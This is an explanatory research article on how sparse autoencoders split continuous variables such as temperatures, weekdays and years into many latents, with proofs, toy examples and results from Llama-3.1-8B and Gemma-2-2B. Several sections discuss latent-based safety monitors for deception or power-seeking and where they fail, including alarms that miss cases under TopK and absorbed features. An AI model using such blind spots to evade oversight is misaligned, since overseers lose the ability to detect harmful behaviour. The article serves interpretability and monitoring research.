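# How sparse autoencoders fragment continuous variables, and what this means for monitoring AI models

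## What is a sparse dictionary, and what is a continuous variable inside a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may hold thousands or millions of them. Researchers describe each dictionary entry from the texts that activate it. The method is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Much of its appeal is for safety, because if some entries correspond to deception or dangerous knowledge, an overseer could watch them while the model runs. But trained dictionaries tend to split a continuous quantity, such as a temperature or a date, into many entries that each respond to part of its range.

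### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. An activation can be treated as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, have 4,096 dimensions. Most SAE work uses activations from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer updates by adding its output.

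SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the properties that a model represents (its features) correspond to directions in activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present:

$$x \approx \sum_j f_j \, w_j$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w_j$ the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j$ its strength on the current input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) divides the hypothesis into two claims: activations decompose into features that we can understand separately, and each feature has a direction. A feature may still be a complicated function of the text, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly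 the vector for "queen". Another reason to expect directions is that network layers consist largely of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature has a direction.

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly represents far more than $n$ features. The model fits them in by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, so a large space can hold very many of them. The overlap causes interference, which means that one active feature looks like slight activity in the others.

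*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with three colours in two dimensions. Red is at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the three arrows are 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, lands on $(\tfrac13, 0)$. So does a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because the green and blue cancel most of the red. The point alone therefore can't distinguish the two colours. But if at most two of the three are ever present together, salmon is ruled out and each point corresponds to exactly one colour. Sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once, makes the packing reversible.

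Small networks can learn such packings on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained one to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

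### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE attempts to undo the packing. Training supplies activations and no list of features, so the SAE has to learn the directions and their strengths together. In the general form that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, set out (here with column vectors), an encoder computes a long list $z$ and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

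$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises a loss with two main parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The function $\sigma$ removes negative values and sets most latents to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, a fixed vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, $S(z)$ penalises latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. The number of non-zero latents on an input is called $L_0$. Many papers also call latents "features", which assumes that each one matches a property the model represents.

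We can work through a small reconstruction by hand, using the three colour arrows as decoder directions and setting the biases to zero. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each arrow and replaces negative results with zero (a function known as ReLU). An activation with 0.8 of red and nothing else is the point $(0.8, 0)$. Its dot products with the arrows are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, so $z = (0.8, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction is exact. Adding 0.6 of green moves the activation to $(0.5, 0.52)$. The encoder then returns $z = (0.5, 0.2, 0)$ and the decoder rebuilds $(0.4, 0.17)$. The correct two latents are on, but both are too weak because the red and green arrows point partly against each other. The squared error is 0.13, a quarter of the activation's squared length. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder separately to reduce such errors over a huge sample of activations.

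Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens. They started training with the encoder set to the transpose of the decoder, as in the colour example, because this helped prevent "dead" latents, which never become active.

The main variants differ in how they keep $z$ sparse. The original method uses an L1 penalty, which sets $S(z)$ to the sum of the latents' values. Gao and colleagues note that this penalty also pulls the values of active latents towards zero. It requires decoder directions of fixed length, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input; *Llama Scope* (2024) applies this design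 to Llama-3.1-8B. BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs, so $k$ becomes an average. In one BatchTopK SAE that Bussmann and colleagues examined, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets the latent to zero below it. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains it with a penalty on $L_0$ itself instead of using L1 as a proxy. The Matryoshka design selects latents as BatchTopK does, but also orders them. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the dictionary is a series of nested smaller dictionaries. Each contains the latents up to some point in the list and must reconstruct the input without the later ones.

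### Variables that have a shape

A direction with a strength works well for a property that is present to a greater or lesser degree, but poorly for the days of the week. Placing the days in order along a straight line puts two neighbouring days, such as Sunday and Monday, at opposite ends.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B represents such variables. They wrote template sentences, changed one value at a time, and recorded the layer 19 activation at the last token. The temperature set had 150 sentences of the form "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside". Another 420 sentences gave a time and a day, 199 gave a year, and about 900 contained a hexadecimal colour code. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to see how the activations were arranged. PCA finds the few perpendicular directions along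 which a cloud of points spreads out most.

The days formed a ring and the years a helix. The temperatures lay along a single strand. The colours covered a bowl-shaped surface, where hue runs in a circle and lightness is the other coordinate. In every case, nearby points had similar meanings.

Researchers call such a curved, low-dimensional set of activations a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". In mathematics, a manifold must meet strict smoothness conditions, and researchers don't yet know whether real activations meet them.

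A manifold's own dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. The linear subspace that contains the manifold usually has more dimensions. A ring is one-dimensional because an angle $\theta$ is enough to locate a point on it, but its points $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ span a plane. A helix is also one-dimensional, since the distance along it is enough to locate a point, but it spans three dimensions. Each dictionary entry is a single straight direction, so a dictionary needs several entries to reconstruct a ring that represents the days of the week, even though only one quantity changes along the ring.

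### Does the model use the geometry?

A shape in a plot might have no effect on what the model does, so Bhalla and colleagues altered the activations and watched the output. For temperature, they sorted the sentences into five to ten bins and averaged the activations in each bin to find its centre. They then marked evenly spaced points on the straight line from each centre to the next. Next, they took one sentence from the middle of the temperature range, appended ", which is", and ran the model repeatedly, each time shifting the layer-19 activation by the offset for one of the marked points. For each run, they recorded the probability that the next word would be "freezing", "cold", "chilly", "nice", "warm", "hot" or "burning".

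The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably as the activation moved along the range. The same happened for days, when the activation moved from the centre of Wednesday to the centre of Thursday and the question was "What day is it?" The sentence stayed the same, so the shift in the activation must have changed the answer. This is good evidence that the model's later layers use the activation's position within this small region, and that the pattern in the plots is more than a by-product.

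This is weaker evidence that the model uses the curve itself in its computation. A network's output always changes continuously with its activations, so a straight path between two centres would lead from one answer to the next even if the two values had unrelated codes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), raises related doubts in discussing earlier experiments by Joshua Engels and colleagues on rings of days and months in two other models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In those experiments, swapping only the contents of the ring's plane between prompts had most of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The plane therefore carries the information, but the swap doesn't show whether the model calculates by moving round the ring. The older GPT-2 small also has clean rings, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. A ring can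 even appear without an underlying circular feature, since one simulation produced something similar by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

The more modest conclusion is enough for monitoring. In these regions of activation space, the activation's position encodes the value of a variable, and the model's answers depend on it. A tool that records only whether something is present will miss part of this information.

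### Monitoring with latents

An overseer using an SAE for safety counts its latents, labels them and raises alarms based on them. To count, the overseer searches the dictionary for latents about a topic and treats the results as an inventory of what the model represents about it. The best-known latents for such an inventory come from Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 33.5 million latents. Shi and colleagues list deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and dangerous or criminal content among these latents' descriptions.

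Those descriptions are labels, and there are too many latents for people to write them all by hand. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual automatic procedure. A language model receives texts on which the latent is strong and texts on which it is weak, and names what the strong ones have in common. To score the label, a language model marks which texts in a set contain the named concept, and the researcher checks how well the marks agree with the latent's actual values. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature manifold.

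An alarm notifies someone whenever a latent's value $z_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. More elaborate versions feed many latents into a classifier. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) does this with a TopK SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o that keeps 64 latents per token. Under TopK, a latent stays on only if it ranks among the 64 largest, so unrelated content in the same passage could push it out and keep the alarm from triggering. The study therefore replaces TopK with JumpReLU after training, which makes each latent's value independent of the others. This precaution applies to single-latent alarms too.

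The standard alternative to a latent is a linear probe. To build one, researchers collect activations, label each for a chosen property, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is high when the property is present. The encoder calculates a single latent in much the same way, but a probe is trained to detect one property, while an SAE is trained to reconstruct whole activations. Researchers can therefore build a probe only for a property they have already thought of and gathered examples of. An SAE can reveal properties that nobody had named, and Peng and colleagues recommend it for this use.

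A high probe score shows that the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it. A low score does not prove that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues show this with two features that share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so that the activation is $f_1 - f_2$. If both features are rare, a ReLU readout recovers them almost perfectly and fails only when they occur together, but the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either.

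Judging an alarm requires two numbers, whether the alarm uses a latent or a probe. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and an alarm fires on 80 of those and on 99 of the other 9,900. Its recall is 80 percent and its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, but more than half of the 179 conversations it sends to a reviewer are harmless. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 20 harmful conversations it missed, but would usually cause more false alarms.

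## Why does a sparsity objective cut one variable into many latents?

A dictionary needs several latents to reconstruct a ring. It can mix a few latents in changing proportions, or it can give each stretch of the ring its own latent. Plane geometry shows when the sparsity penalty gives the second arrangement a lower loss.

### Covering a circle

Take the unit circle as an idealised ring of weekdays, with no other features present. Suppose that only one non-negative latent may be active on each point, and that the dictionary contains $N$ directions at equal spacing. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction, the best reconstruction is the point's projection onto that direction. The projection has length $\cos\varphi$ and misses the point by $\sin\varphi$. The worst points lie halfway between two neighbouring directions, at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each, so

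$$\text{worst error} = \sin(\pi/N)$$

With four latents, the worst error is 71 percent of the radius, and with twelve it is 26 percent. Getting the worst error below 5 percent takes 63 latents, and getting it below 1 percent takes 315.

If two latents can be active at once, four latents pointing right, up, left and down reconstruct every point exactly. The point at angle $\theta$ has coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so one horizontal latent takes the value $|\cos\theta|$ and one vertical latent takes the value $|\sin\theta|$. Three latents are also enough, because the three colour arrows from the earlier example divide the plane into three wedges, and a non-negative mixture of two neighbouring arrows can reach any point in the wedge between them. Allowing a second active latent therefore reduces the number of latents needed from 63 to three or four, and the error from 5 percent to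 zero.

### The covering bound

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this calculation to features with more dimensions. Suppose a feature occupies a $d$-dimensional subspace, and consider its activations of length $t$. For each activation, the SAE may combine any $k$ of its $N$ decoder directions. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, and every activation must end up within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its reconstruction, then

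$$N \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

The constant $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the extent of the feature, but not on $\varepsilon$.

The proof compares areas. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ directions from $N$. Each choice spans a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and can only reconstruct activations close to that span. On the sphere of radius $t$, these activations form a thin band whose share of the sphere shrinks like $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$, because an activation has to be close to the span in each of the $d-k$ dimensions perpendicular to it. Together the bands must cover the whole feature, so $N^k(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$ can't fall below some fixed number. Rearranging and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound on $N$.

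The exponent determines how quickly the dictionary must grow as we demand more accuracy:

| Feature dimension $d$ | Active latents $k$ | Exponent $(d-k)/k$ | Growth of the bound when the allowed error falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 100 times |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 3.2 times |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 10 million times |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 10 times |
| 8 | 7 | 1/7 | 1.4 times |

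The first row is the circle, where the exact count also grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Dalili and Mahdavi allow negative coefficients, so each direction also covers the opposite side of the circle. A 5 percent error would therefore require 32 directions, compared with 63 non-negative latents, but the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ is the same. When other features and noise are present, a similar bound holds with a larger effective error in place of $\varepsilon$.

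The bound also assumes that the feature fills some patch of the sphere in its subspace. A ring satisfies this, because an arc is a patch of a circle. The helix that Bhalla and colleagues found in representations of years does not, because it is a thin curve in three dimensions. With one active latent, the number of directions needed to cover a thin curve grows only like $t/\varepsilon$, however many dimensions the curve spans.

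The most important condition for fragmentation is $k<d$. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a basis of $d$ directions can reconstruct everything, or $2d$ latents if each can only be positive. For a ring in a plane, two active latents are enough. Bhalla and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B with 64 to 256 active latents, but those latents have to cover everything in the activation, and nothing reserves two of them for the ring.

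Dalili and Mahdavi tested what happens when an SAE can use too few latents at once. They built synthetic activations by adding four features at a time, drawn from a pool of 256 whose subspaces had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations and counted how many latents supplied 90 percent of the output within each feature's subspace. A budget of 64 active latents per input is enough even for four 16-dimensional features. With that budget, a 16-dimensional feature used 31.8 latents on average, or about two per dimension, as we would expect from a basis with separate positive and negative latents. When they halved the budget to 32, the average rose to 646.8. The variance explained within those subspaces fell from 92.6 to 47.1 percent, so the extra latents did not come close to compensating for the smaller budget.

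Four-dimensional features used about eight latents at both budgets. This counts against explaining fragmented weekdays by the covering bound alone, because the features short of latents in this experiment were those with the most dimensions, and the ring of weekdays has only two.

### Why an L1 penalty favours extra directions

An L1 penalty can split even a ring whose basis is already in the dictionary. Take the point at 45 degrees on the unit circle, set $\lambda = 0.1$, and score each possible code by

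$$\tfrac12\|\text{error}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\text{code}\|_1$$

where $\|\text{code}\|_1$ is the sum of the latents' absolute values. If the dictionary has latents only along the axes, an exact reconstruction needs a value of 0.707 on two of them. Reducing both values slightly saves more in penalty than it adds in error, and the best compromise is 0.607 each. The error is then 0.1 along each axis, and the cost is $0.010 + 0.121 = 0.131$. A single latent that points at 45 degrees can reconstruct the same point with a value of 0.9. It costs $0.005 + 0.090 = 0.095$.

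Most of the reduction in activity arises because L1 adds up the distance along each axis. Reaching the point with latents along the axes takes 1.41 units of activity, while a single latent pointing straight at it takes 1. A latent pointing straight at any other point off the axes would also reduce the activity needed to reach that point.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove the general result for a dictionary of $d$ perpendicular unit vectors that form a basis of a $d$-dimensional feature. The L1-regularised risk is the cost of the best code for each activation, averaged over the full sphere of radius $t$. If $d \geq 2$ and $\lambda < t/\sqrt{d}$, adding any other direction within the subspace strictly lowers this risk, even though the basis could already reconstruct every activation.

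The example at 45 degrees also shows why the proof works. The penalty leaves an error of 0.1 along each axis. Switching on a new latent adds $\lambda = 0.1$ to the penalty per unit of activity, and at first reduces the error term at a rate equal to the overlap between the latent's direction and the remaining error. That overlap is 0.141 for the diagonal direction, so switching on a diagonal latent lowers the total loss. It is exactly 0.1 for the existing axis latents, so raising them further doesn't lower the loss. In general, a new unit direction with coordinates $c$ has an overlap of $\lambda\|c\|_1$ on activations whose signs match its own. This is greater than $\lambda$ unless the direction lies along an axis, because $\|c\|_1 > 1$ for every other unit vector.

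A real SAE has a fixed number of latents and learns by small adjustments, so it can't simply add a direction. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore also consider a basis padded with duplicate latents. This basis isn't a local minimum of the risk either, because rotating a duplicate by an arbitrarily small amount lowers the risk.

On the circle we can calculate how far the incentive extends. With $N$ evenly spaced latents (four or more) and the best possible codes, a point midway between two of them costs

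$$\frac{\lambda}{\cos(\pi/N)} - \frac12\left(\frac{\lambda}{\cos(\pi/N)}\right)^2$$

This is 0.131 for four latents, 0.102 for eight, 0.097 for sixteen and 0.0954 for thirty-two. No dictionary can get below 0.095. Most of the gain comes from the first few extra latents, and after that the objective is nearly the same for a fine tiling as for a coarse one.

Even with 32 latents, the ideal codes use two neighbouring latents for about nine points in ten, because a single latent is optimal only for points very close to its own direction. Each latent is active over only about 21 degrees of the circle, and its range overlaps with those of its neighbours.

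*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the limiting case, using the same kind of penalty with ideal codes. It shows that, given enough latents, an optimal dictionary can assign one to each ray of data, where a ray is a half-line starting at the decoder's bias. Extra latents stop helping once no activation has a reconstruction error above $\lambda$. If a ring contained only seven points, one for each day of the week, seven latents would be enough. On a full circle, every point between two latent directions has an error slightly above $\lambda$, so no finite number of latents is enough.

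Continuity alone doesn't cause this splitting. Dorrell finds that for data along a single straight line, an optimal dictionary needs at most two latents, pointing in opposite directions, however many values the variable takes. Two are enough because the bias moves onto the line. In a language model, all features share one bias, and the strand of activations for a variable like temperature may not pass through it. Different temperatures then lie in different directions from the bias, even if the strand is straight, and the argument for splitting applies again.

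### What the encoder can carry out

Both L1 results assume the best possible code for every activation. A trained SAE has to compute its codes with one linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so its loss can't be lower than the loss with ideal codes for the same decoder, and it may be much higher. A direction that would help under ideal codes may therefore not help a trained SAE.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from the unit circle. The SAEs tiled the circle with shorter arcs as the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until dozens covered the circle. For higher-dimensional hollow spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Latents used to tile a common variable are unavailable for rarer features.

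The result changed when the activations varied in length as well as direction. When Michaud and colleagues drew points with lengths between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about $2d$ latents. The SAEs had apparently learned a basis, with one latent for the positive direction and one for the negative direction of each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic, and they call this probably the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds use up many latents.

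The ideal-code theory doesn't predict this, since an aligned latent has the lowest penalty at every length. The encoder is a likely explanation. A ReLU latent switches on when $r\cos\varphi$ exceeds a threshold, where $r$ is the activation's length and $\varphi$ its angle from the encoder's direction. If every activation has length 1, a threshold of 0.985 confines the latent to within 10 degrees of that direction. But if lengths run from 0.5 to 2, the threshold has to be below 0.5 for the latent to respond to a well-aligned activation of length 0.5, and an activation of length 2 then switches it on from as far as 75 degrees away. The encoder can't limit the latent to a narrow range of angles across all these lengths, so it can't achieve the lower penalty that narrow tiles would give.

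If we ignore biases, TopK selection depends only on an activation's direction, because doubling its length doubles every encoder output and leaves their ranking unchanged. Consistent with this, Bhalla and colleagues observe that TopK SAEs divide the space of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B by angle, while L1 SAEs divide it along straight boundaries. The reassuring result from Michaud and colleagues covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and there is no good reason to extend it to TopK.

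### TopK training

Dalili and Mahdavi say that their L1 result doesn't show that TopK favors fragmentation. TopK limits how many latents are active but doesn't penalize the size of their activations. For a circle on its own, with two active latents allowed, the four-latent solution already has zero error, so adding more directions can't reduce it.

Any pressure to split must come from competition for places among the active latents. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to train SAEs to use latents more consistently across inputs, makes an argument of this kind about a model with two latents. In that model, an input can activate either both latents or a single one that points along their combination. If the two codes reconstruct the input equally well, the combined latent leaves a place free under TopK and has a lower L1 penalty. The free place helps only if the activation contains more to reconstruct.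 In language models it almost always does. Nearly all the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained left more than a tenth of the variance unexplained.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that a correct dictionary is unstable when some inputs contain more active features than TopK allows. Even if the dictionary starts with one correct latent for each feature, it isn't at a local minimum of the expected error. On some inputs, one feature's latent is on while another feature is present but its latent has been excluded by the limit. Turning the first latent's direction slightly towards the missing feature recovers part of it. The proof doesn't show that training then produces an orderly series of latents, each covering part of one variable. It is just as consistent with latents that mix unrelated features.

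TopK SAEs can fragment a variable even when they are allowed more latents per input than they need to represent it. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SAEs with 256 latents on a circle, a sphere and a helix, with a little noise added. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs could use four latents per input, more than the two or three dimensions each shape spans, yet individual latents still specialised in local regions. Neither the covering bound nor the L1 result explains this.

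Spare latents may be part of the explanation. A basis for the circle needs only four of the 256 latents, and TopK doesn't favor a basis over a tiling that reconstructs equally well. In the experiment with 256 features, the low-dimensional features stayed compact, but two latents per dimension would have used up roughly the whole dictionary if the dimensions were evenly spread. No experiment here varies only the number of spare latents, so this remains a guess.

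### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues give names to the possible outcomes. In compact capture, one small, fixed set of latents $S$ reconstructs every point of the manifold. Formally, the set has no more members than the manifold's subspace has dimensions, and for every point $x$ on the manifold $\mathcal M$,

$$\Big\| x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, v_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

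where $z_i(x)$ is the value of latent $i$ and $v_i$ its decoder direction. The latents' values then work as coordinates, and they change smoothly as the variable changes. The size limit is slightly too strict for latents that can't be negative. A ring centred on the bias needs at least three of those, and the obvious solution has four, so in practice we should allow about twice the number of dimensions.

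Tiling is the alternative, in which each latent responds to its own region of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling by how much the sets of active latents overlap from one point to the next. In shattering, the sets hardly overlap. A shattered ring of weekdays might have one latent for Monday and another for Tuesday, which almost never fire together. Shattering a larger manifold, such as a longer curve, therefore takes more latents.

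In dilution, several latents fire at each point and neighbouring points share many of them, but no small set is sufficient for the whole manifold. For example, Monday might activate six latents, and Tuesday four of those and two new ones. The total number of latents is often ten times the number of dimensions or more, because several latents cover every region. Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the hardest case to interpret, because the latents neither work together as a small group nor divide the range cleanly.

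An overseer can't tell from a good reconstruction score which of these has happened, because all three can reconstruct the activations accurately and differ only in which latents they use.

### When compact capture is possible

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that compact capture can occur, in what they call the subspace recovery theorem. The manifold must lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, possibly shifted away from the origin, and the dictionary must contain $d$ latents whose directions span exactly that subspace. The SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold must be at most some small value $\lambda$ (an error limit here, and no longer the weight of the penalty). Finally, the dictionary must have low coherence. Coherence, written $\mu$, is the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions, and the theorem requires

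$$\mu < \frac{1}{2d-1}$$

If all this holds, an idealised sparse decoder captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times $\lambda$. The constant grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches the threshold.

The coherence condition is strict. For a ring, $d$ is 2 and $\mu$ must be below 1/3, so the lines along any two directions must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. Any three lines through the origin of a plane include two that are within 60 degrees of each other, so a third direction in the ring's plane always breaks the condition. The four-latent solution also breaks it, because its opposite pairs have an absolute cosine of 1.

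The theorem thus applies only to a dictionary that already has no surplus directions in the plane. It shows that such a dictionary would produce compact codes, but not that training would find one, and the L1 result is a reason to doubt that it would. Published dictionaries don't meet the condition. When Dalili and Mahdavi linked decoder directions with a cosine of at least 0.5 in an SAE for Mistral-7B, they found clusters of more than three latents.

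The proof is also idealised because it keeps the trained dictionary but replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure repeatedly picks the direction that best matches the part of the activation not yet accounted for, and refits all the values after each pick. An SAE's encoder must produce the whole code in a single pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as trading some precision for speed, and researchers call the resulting shortfall the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

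In the earlier example of the red and green mixture, an exact code existed but the encoder did not find it. Similarly, a dictionary might contain the right pair of directions for a ring while its encoder fails to select them consistently.

Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic dataset from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each activation was a 128-dimensional sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on this data, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active per input, and measured how well a few latents could reconstruct each manifold.

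Compact capture occurred only at intermediate budgets. With very small budgets, unrelated manifolds shared latents and each manifold shattered. With large budgets, many redundant latents fired at every point, causing dilution. The best budget is less clear, because the score for compact capture peaked at about 4, while the latents formed the cleanest groups at about 8 to 16. Counting dimensions would suggest around ten, since four of the eight shapes are present at once and the shapes span between two and three dimensions on average. An SAE for a language model has one budget for inputs whose contents vary far more than this, so no single setting is likely to suit every variable.

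## How do feature splitting and absorption differ from tiling?

Tiling is a recent name for one way a dictionary spreads a feature over several latents. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues introduced the older, broader term, feature splitting, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs of increasing size on a one-layer language model and compared the latents. The SAE with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of encoding arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

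Of the three features, one responded more to letters in base64 and another more to digits. The split also revealed a distinction that Bricken and colleagues had not thought to look for. The third feature looked arbitrary until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded readable text.

They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A small dictionary would cover each cluster with one latent, and a larger one would separate the cluster's members. If so, splitting is mostly harmless, and a small dictionary is a summary of a large one. This doesn't work well for a continuous variable, because under an L1 penalty no finite number of latents is enough for a full circle, so larger dictionaries never reach a final set. Latents in one dictionary also both split and merged in the next, which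 didn't look like simple refinement.

### How a general latent develops gaps

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a more troublesome kind of splitting, which they call feature absorption. A general latent remains but stops activating on some of the cases it should cover. For example, "short" starts with S, so a dictionary with one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short" would normally activate both on that word. But if the decoder direction of the "short" latent also contains the "starts with S" direction, that latent can reconstruct both features alone. The general latent can then stay inactive on "short", which makes the code sparser.

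They reproduced it with four artificial features, represented by four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present in 25 percent of activations and the others in 5 percent each, always at strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly.

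Chanin and colleagues then made one of the rare features occur only with the common one, while keeping its overall frequency at 5 percent. After training, the common feature's latent fired only when that rare feature was absent, and the rare feature's latent had a decoder direction that combined both features. The SAE still recovered the other two features exactly. The experiment has no curved features, and the dictionary has one latent per feature, so neither geometry nor surplus latents can explain why the common feature's latent doesn't fire when the rare feature is present.

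Their proof shows why the gap lowers the loss. Let $p$ be the direction of the general (parent) feature and $c$ that of the specific (child) feature, both of length 1 and perpendicular. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Specific latent | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

When only the parent is present, the general latent takes the value 1 and the specific latent 0. When both are present, the general latent takes the value $1-\delta$ and the specific latent 1, and the decoder returns

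$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty changes. The average activity of the two latents is

$$P(\text{both})\,(2-\delta) + P(\text{parent only})$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. With the frequencies of the toy model, 5 and 20 percent, it drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

In this calculation, the specific latent's decoder direction grows from length 1 to 1.41, but L1 training normally fixes the length. If we hold it at 1, the specific latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead. The activity when both features are present then falls from 2 to 1.41, and the average falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The reduction is smaller, but full absorption still gives the lowest average activity in this family of dictionaries. The proof doesn't show that training will find full absorption,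 so we have to rely on the experiment for that.

Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also saw it in a BatchTopK SAE trained on twelve features with an average of two active latents per input, where absorption leaves room for another latent to be active.

The gaps can be incomplete, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. When the strength of the parent feature varied slightly, its latent fired at 0.22 alongside the child's if the parent's strength was 1, and didn't fire if it was 0.75. When the child occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features.

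### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Google's small open-weight Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for it. Their prompts listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation at that word and trained a linear probe for each letter as a reference.

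In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an $L_0$ of 59, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, was 0.81. Precision is the share of a detector's firings that are correct. But latent 6510 did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could name it. Latent 1085 fired instead, as it did on other forms of the word, such as "SHORT".

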